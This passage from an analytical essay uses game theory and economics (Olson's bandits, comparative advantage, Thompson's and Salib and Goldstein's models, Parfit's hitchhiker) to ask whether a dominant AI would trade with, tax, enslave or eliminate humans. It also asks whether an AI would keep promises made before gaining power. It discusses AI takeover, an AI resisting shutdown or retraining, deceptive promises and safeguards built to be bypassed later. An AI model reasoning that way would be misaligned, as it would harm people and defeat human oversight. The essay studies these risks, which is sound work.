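Repeated dealings make the outcome harder to predict. Messina and Wiens point out that any division can then be stable if both parties get more from it than from fighting and each expects the other to stick to it. In the first row of the table, people might therefore get almost nothing or almost 60. If the AI could visibly commit to accepting no less than 119 of the 120, people who expected nothing from a fight would do better to take the remaining 1.

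Thrasher's objection seems right to me as far as the general theory goes, but less depends on it here than one might expect.

Symmetry applies to what each side gains from a deal, not to what each ends up with. With f = 1 and g = 1, the AI and humanity each gain 1, but the AI ends up with 100 and humanity with 1.

### A guaranteed minimum

The philosopher Michael Moehler proposes guaranteeing weak parties a minimum. A party that couldn't meet its basic needs without a deal first receives enough to meet them, and the parties then divide the rest by Nash's rule. Moehler argues that the strong have a selfish reason to accept this, because desperate people will fight.

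Messina and Wiens argue that this reason fails. As they interpret the proposal, people in the example would receive the minimum on top of their ordinary Nash share. Suppose people need 10. If f = 40 and g = 20, they already get 30, so they are not desperate and the AI has no reason to give them more. If f = 1 and g = 1, they get only 1 and may well be desperate. But giving them another 10 would reduce the AI's share from 100 to 90, and it could get 99 by fighting. The AI gains (f + g)/2 from the ordinary bargain, so it would do better to fight than to add a minimum larger than that.

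A smaller guarantee, which only raised people's share to the minimum they need, would sometimes work. If they needed 40 in the first case, the AI could raise their share from 30 to 40 and keep 80, more than the 60 it would get by fighting. People who would die on 30 would have little to lose by fighting, so their threat to fight would be believable. In the second case, though, they could not get more than 2, however believable their threat was.

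### Big and Little

Another example with Big and Little tests what Gauthier's theory offers someone when another person gains more by destroying him than by cooperating with him. Each man can make one happy day for himself or give two happy days to the other. If both give, each has two days instead of one. But Big can also get three happy days for himself by burning Little alive, and because he cares only about himself, he does better by doing so. If Little could offer him only 1.1 days, Big would do better by burning him even if he got only 1.2 days from it. Gauthier's proviso does not protect Little, because it applies only between people who intend to cooperate.

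The example supports the conclusion that Gauthier ties moral status to power. Little's suffering, like the sleeping traveller's, gives a selfish man no reason to hold back. Gauthier can't say that some other part of morality forbids the burning, because he is trying to derive morality from self-interest alone.

Big has another option that the numbers don't cover. He could keep his own day and force Little to give him two more by threatening to burn him. That would give Big three happy days, as many as he would get from the fire. If Little could give only 1.1 days, Big would get 2.1 and would have no reason to burn him for 1.2. As long as Little is easy to control, a selfish Big would often do better to enslave him than to kill him, much as Buchanan's theory predicts. If Little could do nothing for him, Big would light the fire for anything better than the one day he could make by himself.

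## Whether a superior AI would gain from trading with humans

If Little's safety depends on what he can do for Big, people would need something to offer an AI that was better than they were at every kind of work. Economists have a standard reason to think they might have it, the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in the early nineteenth century to explain why countries trade. A party that is better at making everything can still gain by buying a good from another party, if the other party gives up less of other goods to make it.

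Suppose that in an hour an AI can make either 100 units of computing or 100 machine parts, while a human can make either 1 unit of computing or 10 parts. The AI gives up 1 unit of computing for every part it makes, and the human gives up only a tenth of a unit. If she trades the AI 10 parts for 5 units of computing, the AI saves 5 units, because it would have given up 10 to make the parts itself. She gets 5 units for an hour in which she could have made only 1. Both would benefit from exchanging the 10 parts for any amount between 1 and 10 units, and their bargaining strength would decide the amount.

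The AI can still gain from trade as it improves, as long as it is further ahead of her at some tasks than at others. If it learns to make 1,000 units of computing an hour but still only 100 parts, her 10 parts become worth up to 100 units to it. If it instead learns to make 1,000 parts an hour but no more computing than before, it gives up a tenth of a unit of computing to make each part, just as she does, so neither gains from trading.

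### When taking pays better than trading

All this assumes that the human will go on living and working whatever the AI does. Suppose instead that the AI could use the land and energy that keep her alive to produce 50 units of computing an hour. Trading with her saves it 5 units an hour, and even at the lowest price she could accept, trading would save it only 9. The AI would do much better by taking the land and energy and letting her die.

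Ricardo's principle compares trading with leaving each other alone, so it doesn't show that a superior AI would gain more from trading with humans than from robbing them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, makes this objection in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). He points out that comparative advantage doesn't imply that humans could produce more with Earth's sunlight than a superintelligence could. Horses could still do useful work after engines replaced them, but that work wasn't always worth the hay needed to keep them alive.

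Seizure also involves losses. If the AI lost 4,500 units, it would take 100 hours to recover them, since it gains 45 more units an hour than it would from trading at the original price. That delay would matter little to an AI that expected to run for centuries. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* extends the argument to risky rebellions, arguing that an AI would accept worse odds the longer its future or the more efficient it is. On this view, comparative advantage gives an AI a reason to trade with people who already have some protection against it, but adds nothing to that protection.

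The problem gets worse if the AI improves at everything. Suppose it becomes a thousand times better at producing both computing and parts. It still gives up 1 unit of computing for each part it makes, so the human's 10 parts are still worth at most 10 units to it. But if it can also get a thousand times as much out of her land and energy, they become worth 50,000 units an hour to it.

### The comparison with ants

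People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Katja Grace (2023) thinks they misunderstand why. Ants could clean pipes and crevices, mend cracks, chase other insects off crops and look for leaks inside walls. We can't get most of this by force, which only lets us kill ants and take their crumbs.

She estimates that ants would be cheap to employ. A million of them eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost $3 or so in sugar, and she allows $5 to tempt them away from foraging. Judging by how fast meat ants strip a carcass, she thinks a colony could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria every day for that price. A human cleaner in the United States charges around $35 an hour.

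According to Grace, we don't trade with ants because we can't communicate with them. We can't tell ants what we want or make them understand that we would give them something in return, and an ant may not have the memory to keep a promise it made five minutes ago. Humans and AIs would not have this difficulty. They would not need to share all their concepts either, since even being able to tell an ant "go over there and we won't kill you" would be useful.

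That sentence is a threat, though, which shows a difficulty with her argument. We can't force ants to work partly because we can't threaten them. An AI that could talk to people could offer them wages, but it could also threaten them if they refused to work. Better communication makes Buchanan's contract of slavery possible as well as ordinary employment.

Grace concedes that the comparison is in one way too kind to humans. Ants can do many things that we can't, but AI systems will probably at some point do everything we can, which would make us less useful to them than ants could be to us. She adds that this need not happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, so people might remain useful in some niches for a while. Even someone without skills can be worth paying to move out of the way.

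The last suggestion works only while moving people by force takes a lot of resources. A householder who could talk to ants would leave them honey in the garden if that cost less than poison, but would probably switch to poison if it became cheaper. The suggestion also requires that people have somewhere to go, which they would not if the AI had a use for everything within reach.

### An AI that can copy itself

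A busy lawyer hires a typist even if she types faster than the typist, because she can't type and practice law at the same time. An AI could run a second copy of itself to do the typing instead of hiring a human.

In the example, an hour of the AI's time was worth 100 units of computing because its hours were limited. Suppose it can run another copy for 20 units an hour, including the chips, the electricity and a robot body. The copy makes 100 parts an hour, so 10 parts now cost the AI 2 units, and it will pay the human no more than that for them. If she needs goods worth 3 units an hour to stay alive, no wage can both keep her alive and save the AI anything.

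The AI couldn't keep making copies at that price forever. Each copy costs 20 units an hour and can make 100, so the AI would keep adding copies until something they needed ran short. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* treats this as grounds for optimism because humans are limited by time and AI by computing power, which should leave room for both.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, are more cautious. They imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers and is better than people at everything this requires, including maintaining its own computers. If the AI is short of chips, it does best to use them all on primes and hire people to maintain the server racks, perhaps paying them with the formula for a vaccine. People don't need AI chips to live, so employing them uses up little that the AI wants. But if the AI is short of energy, people compete with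 it for that energy, and it has an incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". The argument follows the economist Noah Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*.

Trade will therefore last only if human workers use little of the scarce resource and the AI always has something valuable to do with more of it. Their AI meets the second condition however clever it becomes, because there are infinitely many primes. The first is harder to meet for long, because an AI that was short of chips would want to build chip factories, which need land, water and electricity. Salib and Goldstein reply that a more powerful AI might solve its energy problem, for example by building fusion reactors, and again be short only of chips. That would help people for as long as the AI could produce energy faster than it could build chips to use it.

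### How trade could change the choice between peace and war

Salib and Goldstein also ask whether the law could make trade more attractive than war. Under present law, they think, the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each can attack or ignore the other. A human attack includes shutting an AI down or retraining it, since either would stop it from achieving its goal. With the AI's payoff first, their table is:

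| | Humans attack | Humans ignore AIs |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs ignore humans | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Both sides therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each.

In their model, a right not to be deleted or retrained is a fragile remedy. Humans would still make AIs work for them. An AI must get more than 1,000 under this arrangement, or it would rather fight. Humans must get more than 3,000, or they would rather leave the AI alone, which would tempt it to attack. The two sides together therefore need more than 4,000, which is available if an unopposed attack is worth 5,000 but not if it is worth 3,999.

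Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue those who injure them. An agreement not to go to war would be useless, because the winner would leave no court to enforce it. But a court can enforce a contract to exchange an hour of computing for help with a vaccine. In their model each such exchange is worth 3 to each side, and it can be repeated indefinitely, whereas an attack ends all trade. After 1,667 exchanges each side has earned 5,001, more than the best possible attack would have brought it. The table becomes:

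| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs trade | 0, 5,000 | over 5,000, over 5,000 |

Peace is now stable, but so is war, because a side that expects an attack still does better to attack. How confident the AI needs to be depends on how much trade is worth. Call that value V, and let x be the chance that humans will keep the peace. The AI expects xV from trading and 5,000x + 1,000(1 − x) from attacking, so trading is at least as good when

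x ≥ 1,000/(V − 4,000).

If V is 5,001, the AI has to be 99.9% sure that humans will cooperate. At 6,000 it has to be 50% sure, and at 14,000 only 10%. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while humans could still take everything an AI produced. Giving up that advantage would be a believable sign that humans meant to cooperate, because they would be sacrificing something.

Their calculation leaves out discounting, which they say would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. That is true only if the discount is tiny. If the AI values each exchange at a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is above 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. With a discount of 1% per exchange, the whole series is worth 300. This matters less if there are millions of exchanges a year, as there might well be, because the discount from one to the next would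 then be tiny.

A more worrying assumption is that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, however long it has been trading. If the AI could keep its earlier earnings, it could make 1,667 exchanges, then attack and end up with about 10,000. It would refrain from attacking only if future trade was worth more than the attack. So an AI that was already waiting for people to become easier to defeat could trade with them in the meantime.

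### What happens as the gap grows

The moderately powerful AIs in Salib and Goldstein's model have roughly human abilities, give or take a wide margin. People can reliably control weaker systems, and a high-power system could reliably overpower humanity. Salib and Goldstein write that "We are dead either way" if the first AIs that people consider for rights are high-power.

They think an AI could become very capable before that happened. To disregard the losses and expense of war, it would need cheap weapons that killed people, left everything else intact and worked too quickly for the losers to destroy anything out of spite. To gain nothing from trade, it would need practically unlimited time, computing and energy. They also consider that people might have no work to offer that was worth trading for, but don't think greater power makes this more likely. They conclude that the incentives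 to cooperate are surprisingly robust.

This makes the danger point seem further off than it is. An AI that would lose something from war and gain something from trade would still prefer war if people's resources were worth more to it than both together. The AI in the parts example has limited hours and profits from every trade, but it would still prefer to take the land.

The rights could also widen the gap, since an AI that can earn money can buy computers, influence and weapons. Salib and Goldstein want the rights to come with duties. AIs would have to show regulators how they used their computing power, could not improve their own abilities without human oversight, and would have no right to copy themselves freely. These rules would deal with much of the copying problem if AIs followed them. But a fine deters an AI only while it would rather pay than fight, so the law would be least reliable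 against the AIs that could most easily break it.

They make another proposal that doesn't depend on the AI respecting the law. People could build a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked. This would hurt the AI much more than it would hurt people, because most human computing doesn't need such chips. But the system would only make conquest more harmful to the AI, not make human work more useful. An AI might also look for a way to disable the system before attacking.

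Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence among humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, giving Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks made them more likely to vote for peace. But neither side in these studies could have replaced the other with copies of itself, as a superior AI might be able to do with humans.

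### What human work would be worth

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) models what people could earn once machines can do every job. He distinguishes bottleneck work, without which growth would slow, from supplementary work, which growth doesn't depend on. As computing power expands in his model, machines take over all the bottleneck work, but people may keep some supplementary work. Wages approach the value of what else could be done with the computing power needed to replace a worker, and labour's share of national income approaches zero.

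A worker's wage can hold steady even as her share of the economy shrinks. If the computing that would replace her is worth 10 units, she goes on earning 10 as the economy grows from 100 units to a million, though her share falls from 10% to 0.001%. But this doesn't guarantee that 10 units will be enough to live on.

The economists Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of the argument that humans could gain from trading with ants. On that reading, the paper is discouraging. According to Fortune (2026), Restrepo thinks much human work will survive because it isn't important enough to be worth automating. An AI that left such work to people because it had better uses for its computers would lose little if those people disappeared, and it might gain from using the space they had occupied.

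People would be in a stronger position if they kept some of the bottleneck work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) drops Restrepo's assumption that all kinds of work take the same amount of computing to automate. Moving about and handling objects are easy for people but may take vastly more computing than mathematics. If essential physical jobs take enough computing, people could keep those jobs for a long time, or indefinitely if the supply of computing cannot grow past some limit. An AI would then have good reason to keep its workers alive, but also to design machines that could do the same jobs with less computing.

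Other writers doubt that wages would cover the cost of living. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, contrasts this possibility with the last two centuries, when average wages rose as automation advanced enormously. *AGI will not make labor worthless* is more hopeful, arguing that people are too unlike AIs to be displaced as horses were. But it accepts that comparative advantage guarantees only that people can find work, not that the work will pay enough to eat. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that horses still have jobs, but there are far fewer horses than before the motor car.

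A common answer is that people could stop relying on wages. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even as their wages collapse, because they will have other income, such as returns on investments. This could happen if the law still protected people's property. But that income can't give an AI a reason to respect their property, because dividends paid to people are resources the AI could have used itself.

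### Which people trade would protect

Of the four levels of treatment, trade mainly supports keeping bargains. A self-interested AI has reason to keep workers alive and pay them what it promised if it will need them again and they are worth more to it than the resources they live on. It has no reason to offer fair terms, since it saves more by paying less, and it need not care about anyone.

Even this protection might not reach many people. Salib and Goldstein treat humanity as a single player, but an AI that needed a million technicians would gain nothing by feeding the other eight billion people. The technicians could ask that their pay include food and safety for their families. The AI would then have a reason to hire people who asked for less, unless the technicians had skills nobody else had or all the workers bargained together.

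An AI could also profit from people without hiring them. In a model by Thompson (2025), the AI takes a share of whatever people produce.

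## Whether a dominant AI would tax humans rather than destroy them

A ruler who takes part of what people produce can end up with more than one who takes all of it, because people who keep something go on producing. The economist Mancur Olson worked this out in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) after reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed his territory heavily, but he also used his army against bandits such as White Wolf, and most of his subjects seem to have preferred him to the bandits. Olson wanted to explain why victims would prefer a thief who stayed to one who left.

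### Roving and settled bandits

A roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, since another bandit would take it. People who expect raids produce little, so there is soon little to steal. If one bandit settles down and keeps the others out, next year's harvest matters to him too. He does better by taking a regular share and leaving his subjects enough to make work worthwhile. He also has reason to stop anyone from killing his subjects, and to pay for public goods that raise his revenue by more than they cost. Olson calls the ruler's stake in his subjects' output an encompassing interest. A ruler who receives a third of any rise in national income will keep spending on public goods as long as each extra dollar raises that income by more than three dollars.

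The same self-interest leads the ruler to set the tax rate that brings him the most revenue. He can always spend more than he needs for food and clothing, for example on palaces and armies. Suppose people would produce 100 if nobody taxed them, and produce 1 less for every percentage point of tax. At a rate of 20%, they produce 80 and the ruler gets 16. At 50%, they produce 50 and he gets 25, which is his maximum because a higher rate would shrink output enough to reduce his revenue. He therefore chooses 50%, even though his subjects keep only 25 instead of 64. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf preying on elk.

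Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that real stationary bandits, such as Stalin and Mao, did not behave like profit-maximisers. This is a good objection to Olson's account of dictators, but it seems weaker when his theory is applied to an AI. An AI that plans carefully for a single goal might fit the theory better than any dictator has, if people's output helped it reach that goal.

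### Thompson's four cases

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) applies Olson's reasoning to an AI that gives no weight to human welfare. The AI wants to make paperclips, so it needs zinc, which people own. Thompson considers four situations, each meant to be worse for people than the last.

People can still punish the AI in the first case, such as by fining it or limiting its electricity. The AI would prefer to steal zinc unpunished, but it would rather buy zinc than steal it and be punished. People will punish a theft only if they lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it. If they would lose 30 by punishing, they will punish a theft of 50 but not one of 20. Thompson accepts that some thefts would go unpunished, just as societies tolerate some crime. But an AI that understood this could steal 20 repeatedly, unless people were willing to punish one theft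 at a loss to deter the next.

In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control the neighbouring areas. If the local AI takes everything, people can move some of their production to a rival's area. It may therefore prefer to skim, taking little enough that they stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". It restrains the local AI only if a rival would take less, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent. People also have to be able to leave, but they can't take a mine with them, and an AI strong enough to seize all their zinc could probably close the border.

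The third case has a single dominant AI, or several that collude, so there is nowhere to flee. Here the AI is in the position of Olson's settled bandit. Let S be what it gets from a first complete seizure and s what it gets in each later year, when people have little reason to produce. Let T be the yearly tax it could collect instead. Its patience, d, is the value it places today on one unit that it will receive next year. Taxing for ever is worth

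T + dT + d²T + … = T/(1 − d).

Seizing everything each year is worth S + ds/(1 − d). Taxing is at least as good when

T/(1 − d) ≥ S + ds/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d and rearranging gives Thompson's condition:

d(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S = 100, T = 30 and s = 5, a complete seizure gains the AI 70 this year and loses it 25 in every later year. Taxing is at least as good for the AI as seizing everything when d is at least 70/95, or about 0.74. An AI at that threshold would accept 74 units today in place of 100 next year, which is very impatient by human standards. Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be much more patient, because it can keep backups and has no natural lifespan.

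The same inequality applies to the second case, where s is low because people have left. Competition between AIs can therefore make the local AI more tempted to take everything at once, because it can take less each year. If rivals force it to cut its yearly take from 30 to 10, people keep more, but the AI now needs a d of about 0.95 to hold back.

In the fourth case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs have shaky claims to the same zinc. This sounds like Olson's roving bandit. Thompson's solution comes from Peter Leeson's research on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People produce only enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing worth stealing, and offer to produce more if the AI pays in advance. If the extra zinc would be worth 20 to the AI after subtracting the price, and the AI could get 15 by doing something else, it will pay in advance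 as long as it values the delayed zinc at 75% or more of its full worth.

One strength of this plan is that nobody has to organise a strike. Anyone who produced more than they needed would lose the surplus, so each person has a reason to limit production regardless of what others do. If the AI is patient enough, people receive their highest payoff, the same one they would get if they could punish the AI. This doesn't fit Thompson's statement that their welfare gets worse in each case.

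Thompson allows people to refuse work in the fourth case but gives them no choices in the third. An AI that could seize everything could presumably also threaten people who refused to work. If the threats succeeded, it would get their labour without paying for it. If the threats failed, people under a permanent ruler could also refuse to work until they were paid.

Living at subsistence also takes land and energy, which the AI might want for itself. Restrepo notes the same problem with his own argument that advanced AI can't make workers worse off as a group. He argues that they could always set up a zone without it and live as before, but this fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for other finite resources.

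### Patience and a secure hold

Thompson concludes that people face full confiscation only if they can't punish the AI or flee from it, and the AI is impatient. But even an AI that expects to exist for a million years may act impatiently if it might soon lose control of its subjects. Olson points out that a ruler who cares only about the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield in that year. He thinks subjects have therefore had good reason to mean it when they said "long live the king".

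In *On the Ends of the State*, Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. By 2009 the FDLR, an armed group from Rwanda, controlled most villages in one chiefdom. It ran courts, collected taxes and rarely attacked the villages it controlled. Affection is an unlikely explanation, because the group had weak ties to the people there and a reputation for brutality elsewhere. In 2007 and 2008 it took about $500 a year from each village in poll tax and about $83 through pillage.

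In 2009, Congolese and United Nations troops drove the group out of these villages without destroying it. The fighters regrouped in a nearby forest, and their pillaging rose by 350% in the same villages but did not change elsewhere. The researchers ruled out retaliation and fighting with the army as explanations. A member of an armed group told them that "the bandit is only your friend if he gets something out of it". A later version of the study, *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, reports that negotiating with rebels did not set off pillaging, though it encouraged new rebel groups to form.

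If an AI has a chance h each year of losing its subjects for good, Thompson's condition should use d(1 − h) in place of d. With d = 0.99 and the payoffs above, a yearly risk of about 26% is enough to make seizure the better choice. So even an extremely patient AI would plunder people if its hold on them were insecure enough.

### Replacing the taxpayers

All four cases assume that people produce something the AI can't get with fewer resources some other way. Thompson defends this assumption only in a footnote, by appealing to comparative advantage, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that people's work is worth the resources they live on. Olson gives an example of this problem among humans, saying that hunter-gatherers had little or no reason to keep slaves because captives couldn't produce enough beyond their own needs to justify the effort of guarding them.

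Thompson's AI has no way to replace people, but the model is easy to extend. Suppose the AI can spend K once on machines that do people's work. From then on it gets M a year from the machines and from the land and energy that people used to use. Replacement is worth M/(1 − d) − K, so it is better than taxing when

M − T > K(1 − d).

With T = 30, M = 40 and K = 500, the AI's choices are worth the following amounts:

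| Patience (d) | Tax every year | Seize everything | Replace people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 105 | −420 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 145 | −100 |
| 0.98 | 1,500 | 345 | 1,500 |
| 0.99 | 3,000 | 595 | 3,500 |

The AI taxes people only if d is between about 0.74 and 0.98. Below that range it plunders them, and above it the AI replaces them with machines, because the extra 10 a year is worth the initial outlay. Thompson treats patience as a protection for people, but in this example too much patience puts them at risk. An AI with backups and no natural lifespan could easily have a d above 0.98.

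The figures are invented, and others would give a different range. If M were no greater than T, the AI would never replace people, however patient it was. That could happen if some essential physical work took so much computing that people remained the cheapest way to do it. But K would probably fall as the AI got better at building machines, and at K = 100 the AI gains from replacing people for any d above 0.9. An AI that found 500 too expensive today could also keep taxing people while it waited, and in less than 17 years their taxes would add up to the full cost of replacing them.

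Even if the AI never replaced people, its interest in them might not be very encompassing. Olson's ruler depends on his subjects for most of his income. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 10²⁸ for everyone alive, and that computers might eventually perform 10⁵⁴. An AI with that much computing would lose almost nothing if people stopped paying taxes, and Restrepo himself concludes that "we would not be missed". The resources people used might also be negligible to it. In that case, it would have almost no reason to protect people and perhaps only a slight reason to get rid of them.

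Some governments already get most of their money from sources such as oil rather than from their citizens' work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) compares governments that come to live on AI profits to these rentier states, and argues that such governments would have less reason to develop people's skills and that people would lose one of the main supports of democracy. Rulers of oil states have not generally killed off the citizens they don't need, and some pay them generously. But those rulers can fear a revolt, and they often share a religion or family ties with their citizens, so their example is only mildly reassuring about an AI.

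### How a farmed population would live

In the paper's conclusion, Thompson considers an AI that owned people. It would be a "rational slave-owner", who would give them food, healthcare and education as long as this increased what it could extract from them over time, and would not torture them if torture reduced their output. Thompson therefore thinks its self-interest would protect people from gratuitous cruelty.

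Self-interest would still allow cruelty that benefited the AI. Slave-owners whipped people to make them work harder, and an AI would have the same reason to use pain if it worked better than rewards. How well the AI cared for each person would also depend on how much that person's work was worth to it. It might treat a sick child who had decades of work ahead of her but let her grandfather die, unless grief or anger would make the family work less. It would also influence how many people there were, just as a rancher keeps only as many cattle as the ranch can profitably support.

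So taxation would provide survival, the first of the four levels of treatment, for people who brought in more than it took to keep them. It might also provide the second, kept bargains. Thompson points out that rulers sometimes limit their own power because subjects invest more when they trust the limits. An AI might fix its tax rate, or promise a hearing before it took anyone's property, if the extra output was worth more to it than the freedom it gave up. Olson is less hopeful about such promises, since no court can enforce them against an autocrat. People might produce less than they could because they didn't trust the AI, even when it meant to keep its word.

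Even if a dominant AI would tax humans rather than destroy them, it doesn't follow that the terms would be fair. The tax that raises the most revenue is by definition the most the AI can take without reducing its own income. And the AI would have no reason to care about its taxpayers for their own sake.

Even so, *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2020) reports that Congolese villagers were better off under a settled bandit from a militia or the army. When demand for coltan rose, armed groups set up at the mines because coltan is too bulky to hide. Gold is easy to hide, so they taxed the villages where miners spent their earnings. If an AI could watch everything, its subjects could not improve their position by hiding what they had. Henn and colleagues also found that people considered security effective in only 22% of the villages under the FDLR, compared with 38% of the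 others.

Thompson also discusses an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example by polluting. He suggests people could pay it to stop. It is hard to see what they would pay with, since an AI that needed nothing they had would have no use for the payment, and if it did want something, it could take it.

### Whether rival AIs would protect people

Rival AIs could help people by giving them somewhere to flee. They might also compete for human support. If two AIs were almost equally strong, human help could decide which won, so each would have reason to offer people good terms, at least until the contest was over.

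But people who make one AI stronger are a target for its enemies. If a rival can't capture them, it gains by killing them or wrecking what they produce, much as air forces in the Second World War bombed factories and the cities around them. The Congolese villagers suffered a milder version of this when the army attacked the armed group and pillaging followed. War also takes resources, and an AI fighting for its survival would have little reason to leave people anything it could use that year.

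In the model with replacement, rivalry might protect people if it is mild but ruin them if it is intense. Suppose again that d is 0.99, so a perfectly secure AI would replace people. If the AI has a 5% chance each year of losing its territory to a rival, its effective patience falls to about 0.94. It then does better to tax people, because it might not keep the machines long enough to recover what it spent on them. If the risk is 30%, its effective patience falls to about 0.69 and it plunders people instead.

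The calculation assumes that a victorious rival would take the machines as well as the people. If the AI worried mainly that its people would run away or help the enemy, it would have more reason to replace them with machines it could rely on.

A balance of power has sometimes led to something better than plunder. Olson argues that democracy began in England because no faction was strong enough to rule alone after the civil wars of the seventeenth century. The leading groups settled for a Parliament that included them all, with independent courts to protect them from one another. He adds that such a settlement is unlikely if each leader can hold a separate territory, because the result may then be several small autocracies. AIs that each controlled their own region would be in the same position as those leaders.

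The English settlement at first included only groups with enough power to matter. Olson says others won the vote later because it was profitable to deal with them and expensive to suppress them. People living among several powerful AIs would need similar advantages to be included in any settlement. Without those advantages, peace between the AIs might leave people worse off, for example if the AIs agreed to return anyone who fled.

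## Promises an AI makes before it becomes powerful

An AI that could one day take whatever it wanted may start out on computers that people can switch off. During that time people can bargain with it, because they decide whether it gets to grow. They might let it become a superintelligence in return for a promise to spend a good part of the universe's resources on a future that people would like. Both sides could gain. An AI that people switch off achieves nothing, so it would do better with 90% of the future than with none, and people would get far more than they could win from a superintelligence by force. But the AI's part of the deal would come last, when nobody could force it to keep its promise.

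### The hitchhiker's promise

Parfit describes another case of the same problem in *Reasons and Persons*. A man's car breaks down in the desert, and only one other driver comes past. He offers her a large reward for taking him home, but he can't pay until they get there. He cares only about his own interests, and he can't lie convincingly. He knows that paying her will do him no good once he is home, so he can't sincerely promise to pay. She sees that he is lying and drives off. He would have done better if he were someone who keeps promises even when doing so is worse for him.

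An online reference article, *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, points out that the driver may only need to be fairly good at reading faces. Suppose the man values his life at $1,000,000 and the reward is $1,000. If she would rescue an honest man 50% of the time and a dishonest one 49.9% of the time, honesty is worth $499,500 to him on average and dishonesty $499,000.

An AI would be promising much more than a thousandth of what it stood to gain. Let s be the share of the future that it promises, p the chance that people would release a trustworthy AI, and a the chance that they would release a deceitful one. A trustworthy AI can expect p(1 − s) and a deceitful one can expect a, so being trustworthy is better for the AI when

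s < 1 − a/p.

If p is 90% and a is 45%, the AI does better to be trustworthy as long as it has promised less than half of the future. If people can't tell trustworthy AIs from deceitful ones, a equals p, and the AI does better to be deceitful however little it has promised. As in Gauthier's argument, the answer depends on how well others can detect an agent's disposition.

Philosophers disagree about what the man should do once he is home. Causal decision theorists judge an act by what it will cause, so they would tell him to keep his money. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue instead that an agent should ask which answer from its decision procedure would have the best results, including through other people's predictions of that answer. The driver's prediction depends on how the man decides, so if he follows their theory, he will pay, and she rescues him because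 she predicts this.

A superintelligence might reason this way too. But the theory tells the man to pay only because the driver wouldn't have rescued him otherwise. If she picks up anyone who looks honest, and he can fake that look, the theory gives him no reason to pay.

### Why the AI might not pay

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the bargain with an AI that is not yet powerful in *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They imagine a laboratory that knows a reckless rival is two months from building a superintelligence. That superintelligence would kill everyone and destroy the laboratory's own AI, so the laboratory and its AI both have a strong reason to make a deal. Yudkowsky and Soares still think the laboratory should refuse.

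Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the AI would value keeping promises for its own sake. People who keep their promises get a good reputation, which brings them more deals. But this benefit comes late, and a general dislike of cheating probably evolved more easily than an instinct for keeping only the promises that benefit them. AI training works differently from evolution, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect it to produce the same dislike. Even if an AI did come to care about something like promises, they think happy and free humans would be an unlikely way to satisfy it.

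The AI would also have no practical reason to keep its promise, because people couldn't punish a superintelligence. It might try to bind itself in advance, and Yudkowsky and Soares allow that it might succeed. But people couldn't distinguish an AI that had bound itself from one that was lying, or one that was wrong about how it would think after becoming much more intelligent. The AI could offer them tools for reading its mind, but they couldn't tell whether the tools worked. It could also help them build safeguards, but an AI clever enough to design good safeguards could design ones it could later bypass.

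They compare people deciding whether to trust an AI's promise to someone buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to him, a broken one is worth nothing, and the salesman wants $8,000. He should buy if at least 80% of the cars on offer work. But if the salesmen can see that he knows nothing about cars, they will show him the broken ones. He needs to learn how to inspect a car, because it won't help to collect more assurances from the salesmen or tell himself that he has no other option. A better offer from the AI wouldn't help people either, since an AI that didn't intend to keep its promise could offer 99% of the future as easily as 1%.

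Yudkowsky and Soares also point to the treaties that European colonists made with Native Americans. Europeans broke some of these treaties when they wanted the land and the tribes could no longer resist. In effect, they were playing the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the tribes. They still had to deal with other nations, but the damage to their reputation didn't stop them. Yudkowsky and Soares mention exceptions, including Europeans who mostly kept their agreements and rulers who generously rewarded foreign supporters. But people often have some sense of honour, and an AI without one would have less to restrain it than the colonists had.

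The claim about honour is the least certain part of Yudkowsky and Soares's case. Developers train AIs on an enormous amount of human writing, and some regard for promises might survive as the AIs become more intelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, but they expect this to change with greater intelligence, much as adults don't feel bound by what they promised at the age of four. That prediction could be wrong. Even so, people deciding whether to release an AI wouldn't know whether its sense of honour would last.

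### Agents that can read each other

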